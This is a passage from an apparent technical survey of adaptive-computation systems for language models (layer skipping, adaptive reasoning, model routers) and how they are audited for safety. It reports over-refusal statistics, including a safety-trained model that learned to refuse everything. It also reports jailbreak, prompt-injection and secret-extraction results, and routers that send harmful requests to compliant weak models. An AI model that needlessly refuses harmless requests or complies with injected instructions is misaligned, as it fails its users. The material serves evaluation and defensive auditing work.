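| Harmful answers, JailbreakBench Attacks | 4.50% | 41.00% | 21.00% |
| Needless refusals, harmless WildJailbreak prompts | 21.88% | 5.47% | 8.59% |
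| Needless refusals, XSTest | 4.40% | 12.00% | 4.00% |

SafeDepth gave fewer harmful answers than FlexiDepth on every test, but its 30.21% on WildJailbreak is still more than three times the reference model's rate. On 96 prompts it means 29 harmful answers, one fewer than DiffSkip. Even the comparison with FlexiDepth is uncertain there. The difference of 11 answers could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.3 times what chance would typically produce, depending on how many prompts the two systems both failed, which Li and Harris don't report. The evidence from human-written jailbreaks is much stronger, since those rates fit 1,600 prompts. (SafeDepth's 5.72% on HarmBench doesn't match any whole number of answers out of 159, the total that fits every other system, so it may come from a different sample.)

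Part of the gap between Llama and the adaptive systems is that the adaptive systems are more likely to answer anything phrased like a jailbreak. Llama refused more than a fifth of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, while SafeDepth refused fewer than a tenth. Someone using a model to write fiction might even prefer SafeDepth. But this tendency can't fully explain FlexiDepth's results, because FlexiDepth refused more of the harmless XSTest prompts than Llama did and also gave more harmful answers.

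SafeDepth's savings also disappeared on harmful requests. It used 30% less computation than the full model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but 35% more on WildJailbreak, where FlexiDepth used 78% more. Refusals are short, and Llama's answers averaged 123 tokens, compared with 252 for SafeDepth and 358 for FlexiDepth, so the extra tokens outweighed the computation saved on each token.

### Whether skipping is the cause

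There is strong evidence that skipping layers causes the harm in FlexiDepth. When Li and Harris made the same checkpoint run every layer, its harmful-response rate on WildJailbreak fell to 7.6%, close to Llama's 8.33%. Running every layer would not have repaired the model if training had damaged it permanently. The repaired model still differed from Llama, refusing 7.2% of XSTest prompts compared with Llama's 4.4%. FlexiDepth also replaces each skipped layer with an adapter, so a better adapter might reduce the harm.

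DiffSkip's 31.25% is harder to interpret. It may reflect lost refusals, but DiffSkip also had trouble finishing its answers to WildJailbreak, which fell into repetitive loops 92% of the time and nearly always ran to the limit of 1,024 tokens. Li and Harris didn't report what happened when they restored its layers.

ARM doesn't skip layers, so layer skipping can't explain its harmful responses. Wu, Xie and colleagues started from a base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions. They fine-tuned it on 10,800 maths questions, each with solutions in all four formats, then used reinforcement learning on 19,800 more questions about maths and common sense. None of this taught the model to refuse. It probably made the model better at answering any request completely, which could raise the harmful-response rate even if ARM always reasoned at length.

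Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, found that retraining alone, without a selector, can make models less safe. They compared instruction-tuned models with versions that had further training in reasoning. Average accuracy on MATH500, a set of maths problems, rose from 49.8% to 70.8%. But in models that learned to reason by imitating a stronger model, the safety score on a set of adversarial prompts fell from 80% to 20%. Fine-tuning on written reasoning raised the refusal rate for ordinary questions about ethics from 0.5% to 83%.

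ARM lets users specify the reasoning format, so an auditor could run the same trained model once with long reasoning on every request and once choosing its own format. Any difference in the results would come from the choice of format. Wu, Xie and colleagues also trained a version that came to use long reasoning almost always, which would be a better reference model than the untrained base. Li and Harris tested neither this version nor ARM with long reasoning forced on, so the rise from 38.7% to 89.8% is weak evidence about the effect of adaptive reasoning itself.

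Plan-and-Budget requires no retraining, but it changes the prompt by splitting the request into sub-questions. If the request is harmful, each sub-question might look innocent, whatever the token budget. An auditor could separate the effect of splitting from the effect of the budgets by keeping the sub-questions and removing the budgets. Li and Harris applied the method to an instruction-tuned model with 7 billion parameters. Lin and colleagues had designed and tested it on much larger reasoning models, with 32 to 70 billion parameters where the size is public.

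### Whether longer reasoning makes answers safer

A model that reasons before it answers has a chance to recognize that a request is dangerous. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tests how much four open models use that chance. The test used 2,500 harmful prompts, chosen to be difficult, and 2,885 harmless ones, and four classifiers voted on whether each answer was a refusal.

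They first tried to predict whether the model would refuse or comply before it had written any reasoning. A simple classifier that read the model's internal state at the first reasoning token did this with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. (AUROC is the ranking measure that Li and Harris used, and guessing scores 0.5.) The first word alone predicted almost nothing, so the signal was in the internal state.

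This doesn't prove that the reasoning is useless, since a model may be right about an obvious request from the start. The researchers therefore cut the reasoning off partway and generated eight final answers from each fragment. If a fraction $q$ of the answers are refusals, $4q(1-q)$ is 1 when the answers split evenly between refusing and complying, and 0 when they all agree. With the first 20% of the reasoning, the average was already below 0.2. A fragment would score 0.19 if 95% of its answers agreed, so the outcome was mostly settled by then.

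Ri and colleagues also compared each model with reasoning on and off, sampling 32 answers per prompt in each condition. The majority outcome stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts. Among the prompts that changed, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more with both harmful and harmless requests with reasoning on, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more of both. Reasoning therefore shifted each model's balance between harmful answers and needless refusals but did not reduce both. The changes are still large enough to matter in an audit, because a selector that turns reasoning on and off could change the safety outcome for 3% to 30% of similar requests.

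In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025), Wu, Xiang and colleagues varied the length of the reasoning instead of switching it off. They tested 12 open models with budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. If a model was still reasoning when it reached the budget, they made it answer. If it stopped early, they added the word "Wait" to keep it going.

The effect of a larger token budget depended on the kind of attack. In prompt injection, text that the model is processing contains an instruction it should ignore. QwQ-32B ignored such instructions about 35% of the time with a budget of 100 tokens and 75% with 16,000. When attackers tried to extract a secret from the prompt, the rate at which it protected the secret rose from about 60% to 80%. Refusal rates for plainly harmful requests changed little, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every budget.

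These results assume that nobody sees the reasoning. When Wu, Xiang and colleagues judged the reasoning text itself, longer budgets made it worse. For one 14-billion-parameter model, the share of prompt-injection cases with clean reasoning fell from about 90% to below 20%. They offer a simple argument for why. If each token has at least a probability $p$ of revealing something harmful, the chance that it happens somewhere in $L$ tokens is at least

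$$1-(1-p)^L.$$

If each reasoning token has a one in 10,000 chance of producing unsafe content, the chance that some appears is about 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. A constant chance per token is a simplification, and an injected instruction that appears only in the reasoning may do no harm. But a secret key that appears there is compromised if the attacker can read it. Hiding the reasoning doesn't help when the model can act while it reasons. In a simulation where models could call outside tools from within their reasoning, one model avoided unsafe calls every time with 100 reasoning tokens, but only about 87% of the time with 8,000.

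Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about reasoning. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, they study a model trained specifically to reason about safety. Their method, TARS, first lightly trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model on examples of reasoning about harmful requests. Reinforcement learning then rewards safe answers to harmful prompts and helpful answers to harmless ones, including harmless prompts that look dangerous. In early runs with harmful prompts alone, the model learned to refuse everything and its answers became very short.

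Kim and colleagues trained a comparison model on the same prompts with the same rewards but without reasoning. Across five mixtures of harmful and harmless prompts, TARS gave the better trade-off between resisting attacks and answering harmless requests. It also beat models that had learned by imitating written examples of reasoning. The average length of its reasoning ranged from 290 tokens on requests for hate speech, where the right answer is obvious, to 457 tokens on requests for advice that needs a qualified professional.

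### Reconciling the findings

Ri and colleagues largely agree with Wu, Xiang and colleagues that models decide early whether to refuse plainly harmful requests, and that more reasoning rarely improves the decision. Prompt injection is different because the researchers had explicitly told the model in the prompt to ignore other instructions, and a longer reasoning budget gives it more opportunity to find and apply that rule. A selector that cuts reasoning may therefore have little effect on a chatbot's refusals but make an agent that reads untrusted documents considerably less safe.

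The TARS results are harder to reconcile with the other findings. Ri and colleagues tested six other methods of safety training, two of which used reinforcement learning or learned from preferences, and found that the methods mostly traded harmful answers for needless refusals. They didn't test TARS, and Kim and colleagues used a smaller model and different prompts. Kim and colleagues also found that the TARS model separated attack prompts from harmless ones internally more clearly than the comparison models did, even before it began reasoning. This could reconcile the results, because training a model to reason about safety may improve how it processes the prompt, while the reasoning it writes afterwards may contribute less. Running TARS with its reasoning cut short would test this.

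In Li and Harris's experiments, restoring computation while FlexiDepth processed the prompt (prefill) prevented far more harmful answers than restoring it while the model generated its answer. Ri and colleagues found that the signal predicting refusal rises sharply near the end of the prompt. For refusals, saving computation on the prompt may therefore be riskier than shortening the reasoning. This conclusion is tentative because it combines results from different models and relies on one set of experiments on a single layer-skipping system.

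None of this conflicts with OpenAI's jailbreak results, because gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main differ in more than the amount of reasoning.

### Testing each budget

An operator who wants to offer a setting that uses less computation should test it against the full-computation model, with the same prompts, sampling settings and judge for both. The test should include harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, because FlexiDepth got worse on both WildJailbreak and XSTest, whereas ARM gave more harmful answers but refused fewer harmless requests. If the reduced-computation system has also had extra training, a third run should test the retrained model at full computation. Comparing that run with the original model measures the effect of training, and comparing it with the reduced-computation setting measures the effect of using less computation.

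Ninety-six prompts are enough to detect an increase from 8% to 42%, but few operators would release a system with an increase that large if they had tested it. Detecting a smaller increase takes more prompts. Suppose a setting that uses less computation changes the answers to 5% of harmful prompts from safe to harmful, and the answers to another 2% from harmful to safe. An auditor would need about 600 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting the net increase of three points. One run of the full model can serve as the reference for every setting, so testing five reasoning levels would take about 3,600 answers, 600 from the full model and 600 from each level.

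Testing only the lowest and highest levels of computation would require fewer tests, but it would work only if safety changed steadily between them. FlexiDepth with its layers restored during prefill used more computation than the adaptive system and less than the full model, but it refused more harmless requests than either.

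## What learned routers respond to

A layer-skipping model makes thousands of small choices for each answer, few of which would be meaningful to someone reading a log. A router makes one choice per request, so researchers can change one thing about a request, such as its topic, and see whether the router picks a different model. Ideally, the choice would depend on how much a stronger model would improve the answer, but it often depends on the topic or on which model does best on average.

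The usual measures of a router, average quality and average cost, don't show what it responds to. *Who Routes the Router* lists limited task diversity among the flaws that can make router benchmarks misleading.

### Topic and difficulty

*How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin, 2026) tests five routers on a benchmark called DSC ("diverse, simple, and categorized"). It covers programming, maths, translation, factual questions, general instructions such as writing and summarising, and privacy and safety. Many of the requests are deliberately simple enough that a weak model would answer them as well as a strong one. The maths questions, for example, include 1,000 short word problems and a set of single-operation calculations such as 61 × 18. A cost-effective router would send nearly all of these to the weak model.

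Three of the routers came from RouteLLM and learned to predict people's preferences from 80,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons and 120,000 synthetic examples. One used matrix factorisation, one used BERT, a small text classifier, and one was a fine-tuned language model. Kassem and colleagues also tested two commercial routers on Amazon Bedrock. One chose between Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and the other between Claude 3 Haiku and the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

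The table shows the share of requests each router sent to its strong model. The MT-Bench questions come from an older benchmark and are generally harder than the simple ones.

| Router | One-step sums | MT-Bench maths | Easy LeetCode problems | MT-Bench coding | MT-Bench writing | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 75% | 20% | 4% |
| BERT | 98% | 90% | 100% | 75% | 45% | 8% |
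| Fine-tuned language model | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% | 55% | 48% |
| Bedrock (Llama) | 70% | 80% | 24% | 50% | 75% | 69.3% |
| Bedrock (Claude) | 64% | 80% | 7% | 50% | 70% | 10% |

The RouteLLM routers sent almost every maths and programming question to the strong model, however easy it was. The BERT router even sent a larger share of one-step sums than of MT-Bench maths questions, though MT-Bench has only 20 questions per category, so one question changes the share by five percentage points. One-step sums such as 61 × 18 are unlikely to need GPT-4o. The result on LeetCode, a site for programming exercises, is weaker evidence that the routers ignore difficulty, because a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters probably fails some easy LeetCode problems that GPT-4o solves.

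The Bedrock routers responded somewhat to difficulty, sending the strong model fewer easy questions than MT-Bench questions on the same subject. But topic still mattered a great deal. The Claude router sent Sonnet 64% of the one-step sums but only 7% of the LeetCode problems, although writing a program is harder than doing a sum. Kassem and colleagues first published these results in 2025, so Amazon may have changed its routers since.

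The matrix factorisation router's design suggests why topic has so much influence. It represents each request as a list of numbers $\mathbf{q}$, called an embedding, and each model $M$ as a list $\mathbf{m}_M$. It then calculates

$$P(\text{strong wins}\mid q) = \sigma\big(\mathbf{m}_s^\top W \mathbf{q} - \mathbf{m}_w^\top W \mathbf{q}\big),$$

where $s$ and $w$ are the strong and weak models, $W$ is a table of learned weights and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Embeddings tend to place texts about the same subject close together. An easy sum and a hard maths problem can therefore get nearly the same score.

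An experiment with the threshold, the score above which a request goes to the strong model, supports this explanation. When Kassem and colleagues raised the threshold to between 0.6 and 0.8, the share of MT-Bench maths questions going to GPT-4o fell from 100% to zero. The router had evidently given all of these questions similar scores. An operator who raises the threshold to save money on easy maths questions would also stop sending hard ones to the strong model.

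Even so, the RouteLLM routers may have been working as intended. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) points out that RouteLLM learns which model people prefer and never estimates difficulty separately. If visitors to Chatbot Arena nearly always preferred the strong model's code, a router that sends every coding request to that model is predicting their votes correctly.

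The choice of weak model also has little effect on the routers' decisions. The matrix factorisation router sent 56 of 200 simple factual questions to the weak model, whether that was Llama-3 8B or Mistral-7B. Reusing a router with a new weak model avoids retraining, but works only if the new model does badly on the same kinds of request as the old one.

Wording added to a request can also shift a router's choice.

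### Where harmful requests went

DSC includes 50 harmful requests, such as one for instructions on committing mail fraud. Three of the five routers sent at least 90% of them to the weak model. The fine-tuned language model sent 24 of the 50 to the strong model, about what a coin toss would do, and the Llama router on Bedrock sent most of them there. (Its 69.3% doesn't correspond to a whole number of requests out of 50, so its sample must have been different.)

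With the RouteLLM routers, whether a user got a harmful answer depended largely on which model received the request. Kassem and colleagues paired GPT-4o with Mistral-7B and found that Mistral complied with every harmful request, while GPT-4o refused every one that was plainly worded. The share of plainly worded harmful requests that got a harmful answer therefore equals the share that the router sent to Mistral. In the table, that share is 96% for the matrix factorisation router and 52% for the fine-tuned language model. However, GPT-4o complied with 60% of the requests when the researchers disguised them with persuasive arguments.

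The Bedrock results are harder to judge because the researchers measured compliance only for GPT-4o and Mistral-7B. Claude 3 Haiku may well have refused most of the harmful requests it received.

Kassem and colleagues investigated why harmful requests went to the weak model by looking up the most similar examples in the routers' training data. They found close matches for 45 of 48 such requests and suggest that the data might contain a backdoor. Ordinary voting could also explain the routing. A visitor to Chatbot Arena who asks for something harmful and gets one refusal and one answer will probably vote for the answer. A router trained on such votes would learn to send harmful requests to whichever model complies. Retraining a router without the votes in which exactly one model refused would test this explanation.

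### Why routers choose expensive models

*When Routing Collapses* (2026), by Guannan Lai and Han-Jia Ye, describes routers whose choice of model hardly depends on the request once the operator lets them spend enough. In the paper's experiments, the operator sets a limit on the cost of each request. The router excludes every model whose predicted cost exceeds the limit, then picks the remaining model with the highest predicted quality.

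Lai and Ye tested existing routers on RouterBench, a benchmark with 11 models. As the cost limit rose, the routers sent nearly 100% of requests to GPT-4, the strongest and most expensive model. An oracle, a hypothetical router that is given every model's performance on each request and picks the cheapest of the best performers, used GPT-4 for fewer than 20% of requests. Lai and Ye called the routers' behaviour "routing collapse". It persisted when they tested routers on the requests used to train them, so unfamiliar requests can't be the whole explanation.

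The initial explanation was a mismatch between how routers are trained and how they are used. Most routers learn to predict a score for each model, but the decision depends only on which score is highest. On 94.9% of RouterBench requests, the two best models tied, so a tiny error in a predicted score could change the choice. Moslem and Kelleher repeat this explanation in their survey.

That explanation is incomplete, because random errors should favour the cheaper of two tied models as often as the more expensive one. Lai, Chen and Ye (2026) tested this in *When LLM Routers Overpay*, a revised version of the same paper. When they added random errors to the scores, the more expensive of two equally good models scored higher about 50% of the time. When they also gave each model a small bonus that reflected its general ability, this rose to 68–79%. When they shuffled the bonuses among the models,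 it returned to about 50%.

They then looked for such a bonus in real routers by splitting each score into two parts,

$$S_i(q) = \bar S_i + r_i(q),$$

where $\bar S_i$ is model $i$'s average score over all requests and $r_i(q)$ is the part that depends on the request. A router that predicts quality by regression favoured the more expensive model 97.6% of the time. With the averages alone, it did so 98.6% of the time, and with the averages removed, 46.0%. Routers that rank models or copy the results of similar requests showed the same pattern less strongly, while one trained as a classifier had almost no preference.

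The revised explanation is that routers favour costly models by default, and this shows when the cost limit is loose. Suppose a large model answers 90% of questions correctly and a small one 80%. If the router can't recognise an easy question, its predictions will stay close to 0.9 and 0.8, and it will pick the large model whenever the limit allows. In the general formula for selectors, a cost term could outweigh this difference. But these routers use cost only to exclude models, so even a small difference in predicted quality determines which of the remaining models they pick.

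Subtracting a cost from the predicted quality sounds like the obvious repair, but it failed in these experiments. It lowered quality so much that the router never matched the strongest model on any of four benchmarks. Lai and colleagues instead built EquiRouter, which learns to rank the models for each request. It trains on pairs $(i,j)$ in which model $i$ should rank above model $j$. A pair qualifies if

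$$a_i - a_j > \delta \quad\text{or}\quad \big(|a_i-a_j|\le\delta \ \text{ and }\ c_i<c_j\big),$$

where $a$ is measured quality, $c$ is cost and $\delta$ is the largest difference in quality that counts as a tie. The better model ranks higher, and cost breaks ties. For each pair, the router pays a penalty of

$$\log\big(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}\big),$$

where $s$ is its score for a model. The penalty is 0.13 if the right model leads by 2 points and 2.13 if it trails by 2, so training pushes the scores towards the correct order.

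On RouterBench, EquiRouter matched GPT-4's quality at 89% of the cost of using GPT-4 for every request, 8.6% less than the best rival needed. The first version of the paper, which used a different design and data split, reported 77% and a saving of about 17% over the best rival. Removing the tie-break raised the cost by only 0.2 percentage points on RouterBench and by at most 1.5 points on the other benchmarks, so most of the improvement on RouterBench must come from learning to rank models for each request. If an oracle needs GPT-4 for under a fifth of requests, a router that costs 89% as much as always using GPT-4 is probably wasting a lot of money.

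The frequency of ties also depends on how answers are scored. RouterBench mostly marks answers right or wrong, so two correct answers tie even if one is clearer or includes a warning that the other omits. On MixInstruct, which grades answers on a continuous scale, a cheaper model of nearly equal quality was available for only 14.2% of requests.

Routing collapse is a form of over-allocation, so it mainly wastes money. It matters for safety if the model with the best average quality handles dangerous requests badly, because a collapsed router will send it those requests too. A test of average quality won't expose the problem, since the router will score about as well as its strongest model.

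### One score for usefulness, another for security

Zhang and colleagues used a benchmark called SCRouterBench to measure how much the best model for ordinary requests differs from the best one for security requests. Foundation-Sec-8B, which Cisco specialised for security, ranked first on security requests but ninth of 12 on ordinary ones. Qwen3.5-27B ranked fourth on ordinary requests but ninth on security.

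The best budget also differs between security and ordinary requests. Qwen3-Coder-30B did best on security at 120 tokens, but at that budget it scored 40.5% on ordinary requests, about half its score at 4,000 tokens. A refusal fits in 120 tokens, but the solution to a maths problem often doesn't. The researchers also told the model its budget in most runs, so a small budget probably made it less likely to write detailed harmful instructions.

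SCRouter, their router, takes unfinished answers into account. For each action, it predicts quality as

$$\hat Q = \pi F + (1-\pi)\,T,$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the answer finishes within the budget, $F$ the expected quality of a finished answer and $T$ that of a cut-off one. It does this once for usefulness and once for security, because a cut-off solution is rarely useful but a cut-off reply to a harmful request is often still safe.

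A small classifier called a probe then estimates the probability $w$ that the request is a security request. SCRouter combines its two predictions, $\hat Q_U$ for usefulness and $\hat Q_S$ for security, as

$$(1-w)\,\hat Q_U + w\,\hat Q_S,$$

and weighs the result against cost. Suppose a general model with a large budget has predicted scores of 0.8 for usefulness and 0.5 for security, and a cautious model with a small budget has 0.4 and 0.9. Leaving cost aside, SCRouter picks the cautious model when $w$ is above 0.5. If the probe gives a dangerous request a $w$ of 0.1, the general model wins easily, by 0.77 to 0.45.

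### Oracle gap recovery

Zhang and colleagues compared routers by oracle gap recovery, which measures how much of the distance between random choice and an oracle a router covers. If random choice scores 40% at a certain cost, the oracle 90% and the router 70%, the router has recovered 60% of the gap. The full measure covers a range of costs:

$$\mathrm{OGR} = 100\cdot\frac{\int \big(R(c)-\mathrm{Rnd}(c)\big)\,d\log c}{\int \big(O(c)-\mathrm{Rnd}(c)\big)\,d\log c}.$$

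Here $R$, $\mathrm{Rnd}$ and $O$ are the scores of the router, random choice and the oracle at cost $c$. Because the integral uses the logarithm of cost, the step from 1 cent to 2 counts as much as the step from 10 to 20. Random choice scores 0, the oracle scores 100, and a router worse than random choice scores below 0.

SCRouter recovered 60.9% of the gap, compared with 48.0% for R2-Router, the best earlier router. The next table divides the results by type of request. "Familiar" requests come from the same datasets as the training data, and "unfamiliar" ones come from datasets that weren't used to train any router.

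| Router | Ordinary, familiar | Security, familiar | Ordinary, unfamiliar | Security, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCRouter (largest version) | 52.9 | 72.0 | 49.6 | 47.3 |
| R2-Router | 49.4 | 39.1 | 32.5 | 0.3 |
| RADAR (linear) | 44.9 | 27.4 | 38.3 | 19.9 |
| CARROT-KNN | 39.0 | 38.8 | 34.1 | 1.2 |
| CARROT-RoBERTa | 33.2 | 32.1 | 31.8 | −5.8 |
| CARROT-Linear | 34.8 | 30.4 | 27.1 | −9.1 |
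| NIRT | 32.8 | 17.1 | 26.9 | −14.3 |
| MIRT | 32.4 | 17.6 | 25.8 | −15.4 |

On unfamiliar security requests, four of the earlier routers did worse than random choice and two did barely better. They still recovered a quarter to a third of the gap on unfamiliar ordinary requests, so testing only those would have missed the problem. The four probably did worse than random because they had learned which models are generally useful, and some of those models are weak on security.

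R2-Router chose among the same 144 combinations of model and budget as SCRouter, so SCRouter's lead can't come from having more options. Much of it comes from using two separate quality predictors. When Zhang and colleagues merged them into one, SCRouter's overall result fell from 60.9 to 49.9, not far above R2-Router's. Replacing the probe's estimate with a fixed weight lowered the result from 60.9 to 54.0.

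However, oracle gap recovery doesn't measure failure rate. An operator can't tell from a score of 72 on security how many harmful answers users would get, because that depends on how safe the 12 models are.

### What SCRouterBench can't show

Security requests make up 18,987 of the 38,869 requests in the main benchmark, or 49%. Their share of live traffic is surely far smaller, so most operators would gain less than the overall lead of 12.9 points. On ordinary requests alone, the lead was 3.5 points.

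The security category is also very broad. Only 7,000 of those requests are harmful or involve cyber risks or attempts to manipulate the model. The rest cover toxicity, stereotypes, privacy, ethics, fairness and misleading examples, and one task is to predict a person's income correctly. A question about whether two medicines are safe to take together would count as ordinary, so SCRouter would give a dangerous mistake there no more weight than a mistake about a country's capital.

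The probe is the weakest part of the system on new data. It recognised 99.6% of familiar security requests but only 74.2% of unfamiliar ones. SCRouter therefore routes about a quarter of unfamiliar security requests almost entirely for usefulness, however good its security predictions are. The probe also classified only 86.7% of unfamiliar ordinary requests correctly. At the rates for unfamiliar requests, a service that receives 100,000 requests a day, including 1,000 security requests, would miss 258 security requests and treat about 13,200 ordinary ones as dangerous. Some of these ordinary requests would get a cautious model or a budget too small for a useful answer.

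A larger text encoder (the part that turns a request into numbers) didn't improve results on new data. When the researchers held out one training dataset at a time, the smallest version of SCRouter did best, averaging 54.9, compared with 34.7 for RADAR. They suggest that a larger encoder may fit the training data too closely. They also describe SCRouter as "not a safety guarantee".

### Changing one feature at a time

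An auditor with a frozen copy of a router can extend DSC's approach by changing a question's topic but not its difficulty. For example, "How much paracetamol does a 20 kg child need at 15 mg per kg?" and "How much sugar do 20 cakes need at 15 g each?" both come down to 20 × 15. The auditor runs each model on both questions several times to confirm that they are equally hard. The two questions should also be similar in length and format, since a router may respond to those. After that, only the router has to run, so testing thousands of pairs takes little computation.

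If both topics are harmless, the strong model should get about the same share of each. The operator should want it to get a larger share of paracetamol questions, because a wrong answer could injure a child. Routing equal shares of paracetamol and cake questions to the strong model fails to account for this risk, and reserving it for cake questions gives the riskier questions to the weaker model.

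The auditor can also hold the topic fixed and vary the difficulty. The dosage question gets harder if the child has already taken another medicine that contains paracetamol, and harder again if the child has liver disease. The strong model's share should rise as the gap between the two models' success rates widens. If the share stays near 100%, the router is wasting money on easy questions, and if it stays near zero, the router is sending too few of the hard ones to the strong model. The same test works for a model that sets its own budget, except that the auditor measures reasoning tokens instead of the strong model's share.

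Neither test measures whether the answers are safe, so the auditor also has to run safety tests on every model and budget the router can choose, and report the results separately from ordinary quality. Some of the test requests should come from sources not used to build the router, because the earlier routers in Zhang and colleagues' experiments did worst on such requests.

Random choice is a useful minimum standard for a router. Suppose the small model fails on 8% of safety-critical requests and the large one on 1%, and the router sends 30% of these requests to the large model. Picking that 30% at random would give a failure rate of 5.9%. If the router's failure rate is higher, it is sending the wrong requests to the large model, and the operator could improve safety at about the same cost by choosing at random instead.

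## Testing a selector before release

A router that beats random choice in a test may still do worse on new requests, because every test uses a limited sample. Operators also tend to test several versions and release the passing one that uses the least computation, which makes it more likely that the chosen version passed by luck. Hu and colleagues measured how often a version chosen this way breaks its limits on new requests, and proposed a more careful way to choose, Menu-Aware Routing Commitment (MARC).

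### Service contracts

In their study, a policy is a selector with all its settings fixed. For each request, it either chooses a model or declines to answer. Let $A$ be 1 if the policy answers and 0 if it declines, and let $\ell$ be the loss on an answer, for example 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Coverage $C$ is the share of requests that the policy answers, and risk $R$ is the average loss among those answers:

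$$C = \mathbb{E}[A], \qquad R = \frac{\mathbb{E}[A\,\ell]}{\mathbb{E}[A]}.$$

A service contract sets a maximum risk $r^*$ and a minimum coverage $c^*$ in advance. It needs both limits because a policy can reduce its risk by declining hard requests. Suppose a policy answers 800 of 1,000 requests and gets 80 wrong, so its coverage is 80% and its risk is 10%. If a stricter setting declines 300 more requests, including 60 of the 80 it got wrong, coverage drops to 50% and risk to 4%. A contract with a maximum risk of 5% and a minimum coverage of 60% would rule out both settings.

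### Separate data for building, auditing and testing

Hu and colleagues divided RouterBench's recorded answers and costs into 19 groups of tasks. For each group, they used 20% of the requests to build a menu of policies, which they then froze. A procedure used another 20%, the audit sample, to choose a policy from the menu or decide not to deploy any. They used the remaining 60% to simulate future traffic and test whether the chosen policy met its contract.

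If an operator tunes and audits a threshold on the same requests, the threshold will look better than it is, because the operator chose it to suit those requests. Auditing on a separate sample prevents this. The final test sample was for the researchers' benefit, since an operator normally learns how a policy performs on new requests by releasing it.

The researchers repeated this with 20 random divisions of the data and six contracts, each combining a maximum risk of 30%, 50% or 70% with a minimum coverage of 40% or 60%. Each pairing of a division with a contract gave a procedure one opportunity to deploy a policy. The simplest procedure chose the policy that used the least computation among those whose measured risk and coverage met the contract. It deployed a policy in 91.82% of opportunities, and 32.22% of those deployments broke the contract on the test sample.

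Half of these violations were small, missing a limit by less than 2 percentage points, but a tenth missed by more than 7. In most cases, the policy violated only the coverage requirement, meaning it answered fewer requests than promised. Some of the recorded failures were probably due to noise in the test sample, since a policy whose true risk was exactly at the limit would exceed it in about half of all test samples.

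### Why the cheapest policy is often a lucky one

Cheap policies tend to perform close to a contract's limits because they save money by using weaker models or answering fewer requests. A small audit error can therefore make an unsuitable policy look acceptable. Suppose a contract allows a 5% failure rate and a menu has 20 policies that each have a true failure rate of 6%. In an audit of 500 answers, each policy has about a 20% chance of having 25 or fewer failures and so passing. On average, four will pass, and the operator will release the cheapest of them even though all 20 exceed the allowed failure rate.

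A longer menu can also help by including policies that meet the contract by a wider margin. On a different benchmark, Hu and colleagues found that the share of deployments that broke the contract fell from 9.62% with seven policies on the menu to zero with 35.

An operator might try to remove the luck by choosing the cheapest passing policy on one sample and checking it on another. In the RouterBench study, this extra check reduced deployments to 63.00% of opportunities, but 21.08% of them still broke the contract. A fresh sample removes the advantage of having picked the luckiest policy, but a policy just over the limit can still pass by chance. In the example, a policy with a 6% failure rate would get through one time in five. (The drop from 32.22% to 21.08% doesn't measure the effect of selection exactly, because the two procedures deployed in different cases.)

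### How many failures an audit can allow

To avoid releasing a policy that passed by luck, an auditor can estimate how high the true failure rate could plausibly be. Suppose the contract allows a 5% failure rate and the auditor finds 20 failures in 500 answers. The measured rate is 4%, which is within the limit. But a policy that truly fails 5% of the time would show 20 failures or fewer in 17.9% of such audits, so this is fairly weak evidence that the policy meets the contract.

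The exact one-sided upper limit, known as the Clopper–Pearson limit, makes the same point as a failure rate. For $k$ failures in $n$ answers, it is the rate $p$ at which

$$\Pr\big(\mathrm{Bin}(n,p)\le k\big)=\delta,$$

where $\mathrm{Bin}(n,p)$ is the number of failures in $n$ independent answers and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of error. With 20 failures in 500 and $\delta = 0.05$, the limit is about 5.8%. The true failure rate could therefore be above 5%, and the policy should not pass.

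The policy can pass with at most 16 failures. If the true rate were 5%, an auditor would see 16 or fewer failures only 3.4% of the time, but 17 or fewer 5.6% of the time. Sixteen failures is a measured rate of 3.2%, so the policy has to do noticeably better than the contract requires. A larger audit reduces this gap. With about 1,350 answers, a measured rate of 4% would be enough.

Each policy must meet a stricter standard when several are tested. If each of 20 unsuitable policies has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides $\delta$ by the number of policies, so each must pass at 0.25% instead of 5%. The most failures a policy can have and still pass then falls from 16 to 11. Twelve is slightly too many, because a policy with a 5% failure rate would have 12 or fewer failures in 0.26% of audits. To pass a policy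 with a measured failure rate of 4% under this correction, the auditor would need roughly 3,600 answers.

### Learn-then-Test and Pareto Testing

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) turn this reasoning into a general method in *Learn then Test*. For each policy, they start by assuming that its risk is above the limit and calculate a p-value, the probability of seeing results at least this good if the risk were exactly at the limit. They then certify the policies whose p-values are small enough after correcting for the number of tests. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every certified policy meets the limit.

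Because the guarantee covers all the certified policies at once, the operator can release whichever one uses the least computation. If the contract limits both risk and coverage, the auditor calculates a p-value for each and uses the larger one, so certification requires good evidence that the policy meets both limits.

The Bonferroni correction becomes very strict when the menu of policies is long. Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe fixed-sequence testing, which avoids dividing $\delta$. Before looking at the audit results, the auditor puts the policies in order, usually from the most cautious to the one that uses the least computation. The auditor then tests each policy in turn at the full 5% level, but must stop at the first one that fails.

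Suppose the first seven of the 20 policies have 6, 9, 13, 15, 16, 19 and 14 failures in 500 answers. With fixed-sequence testing, the auditor certifies the first five, stops at the sixth and never tests the seventh, although its 14 failures would have been few enough to pass. With the Bonferroni correction, only the first two of the seven would pass. A good order therefore helps a lot, but if a poor policy comes first, the auditor certifies nothing.

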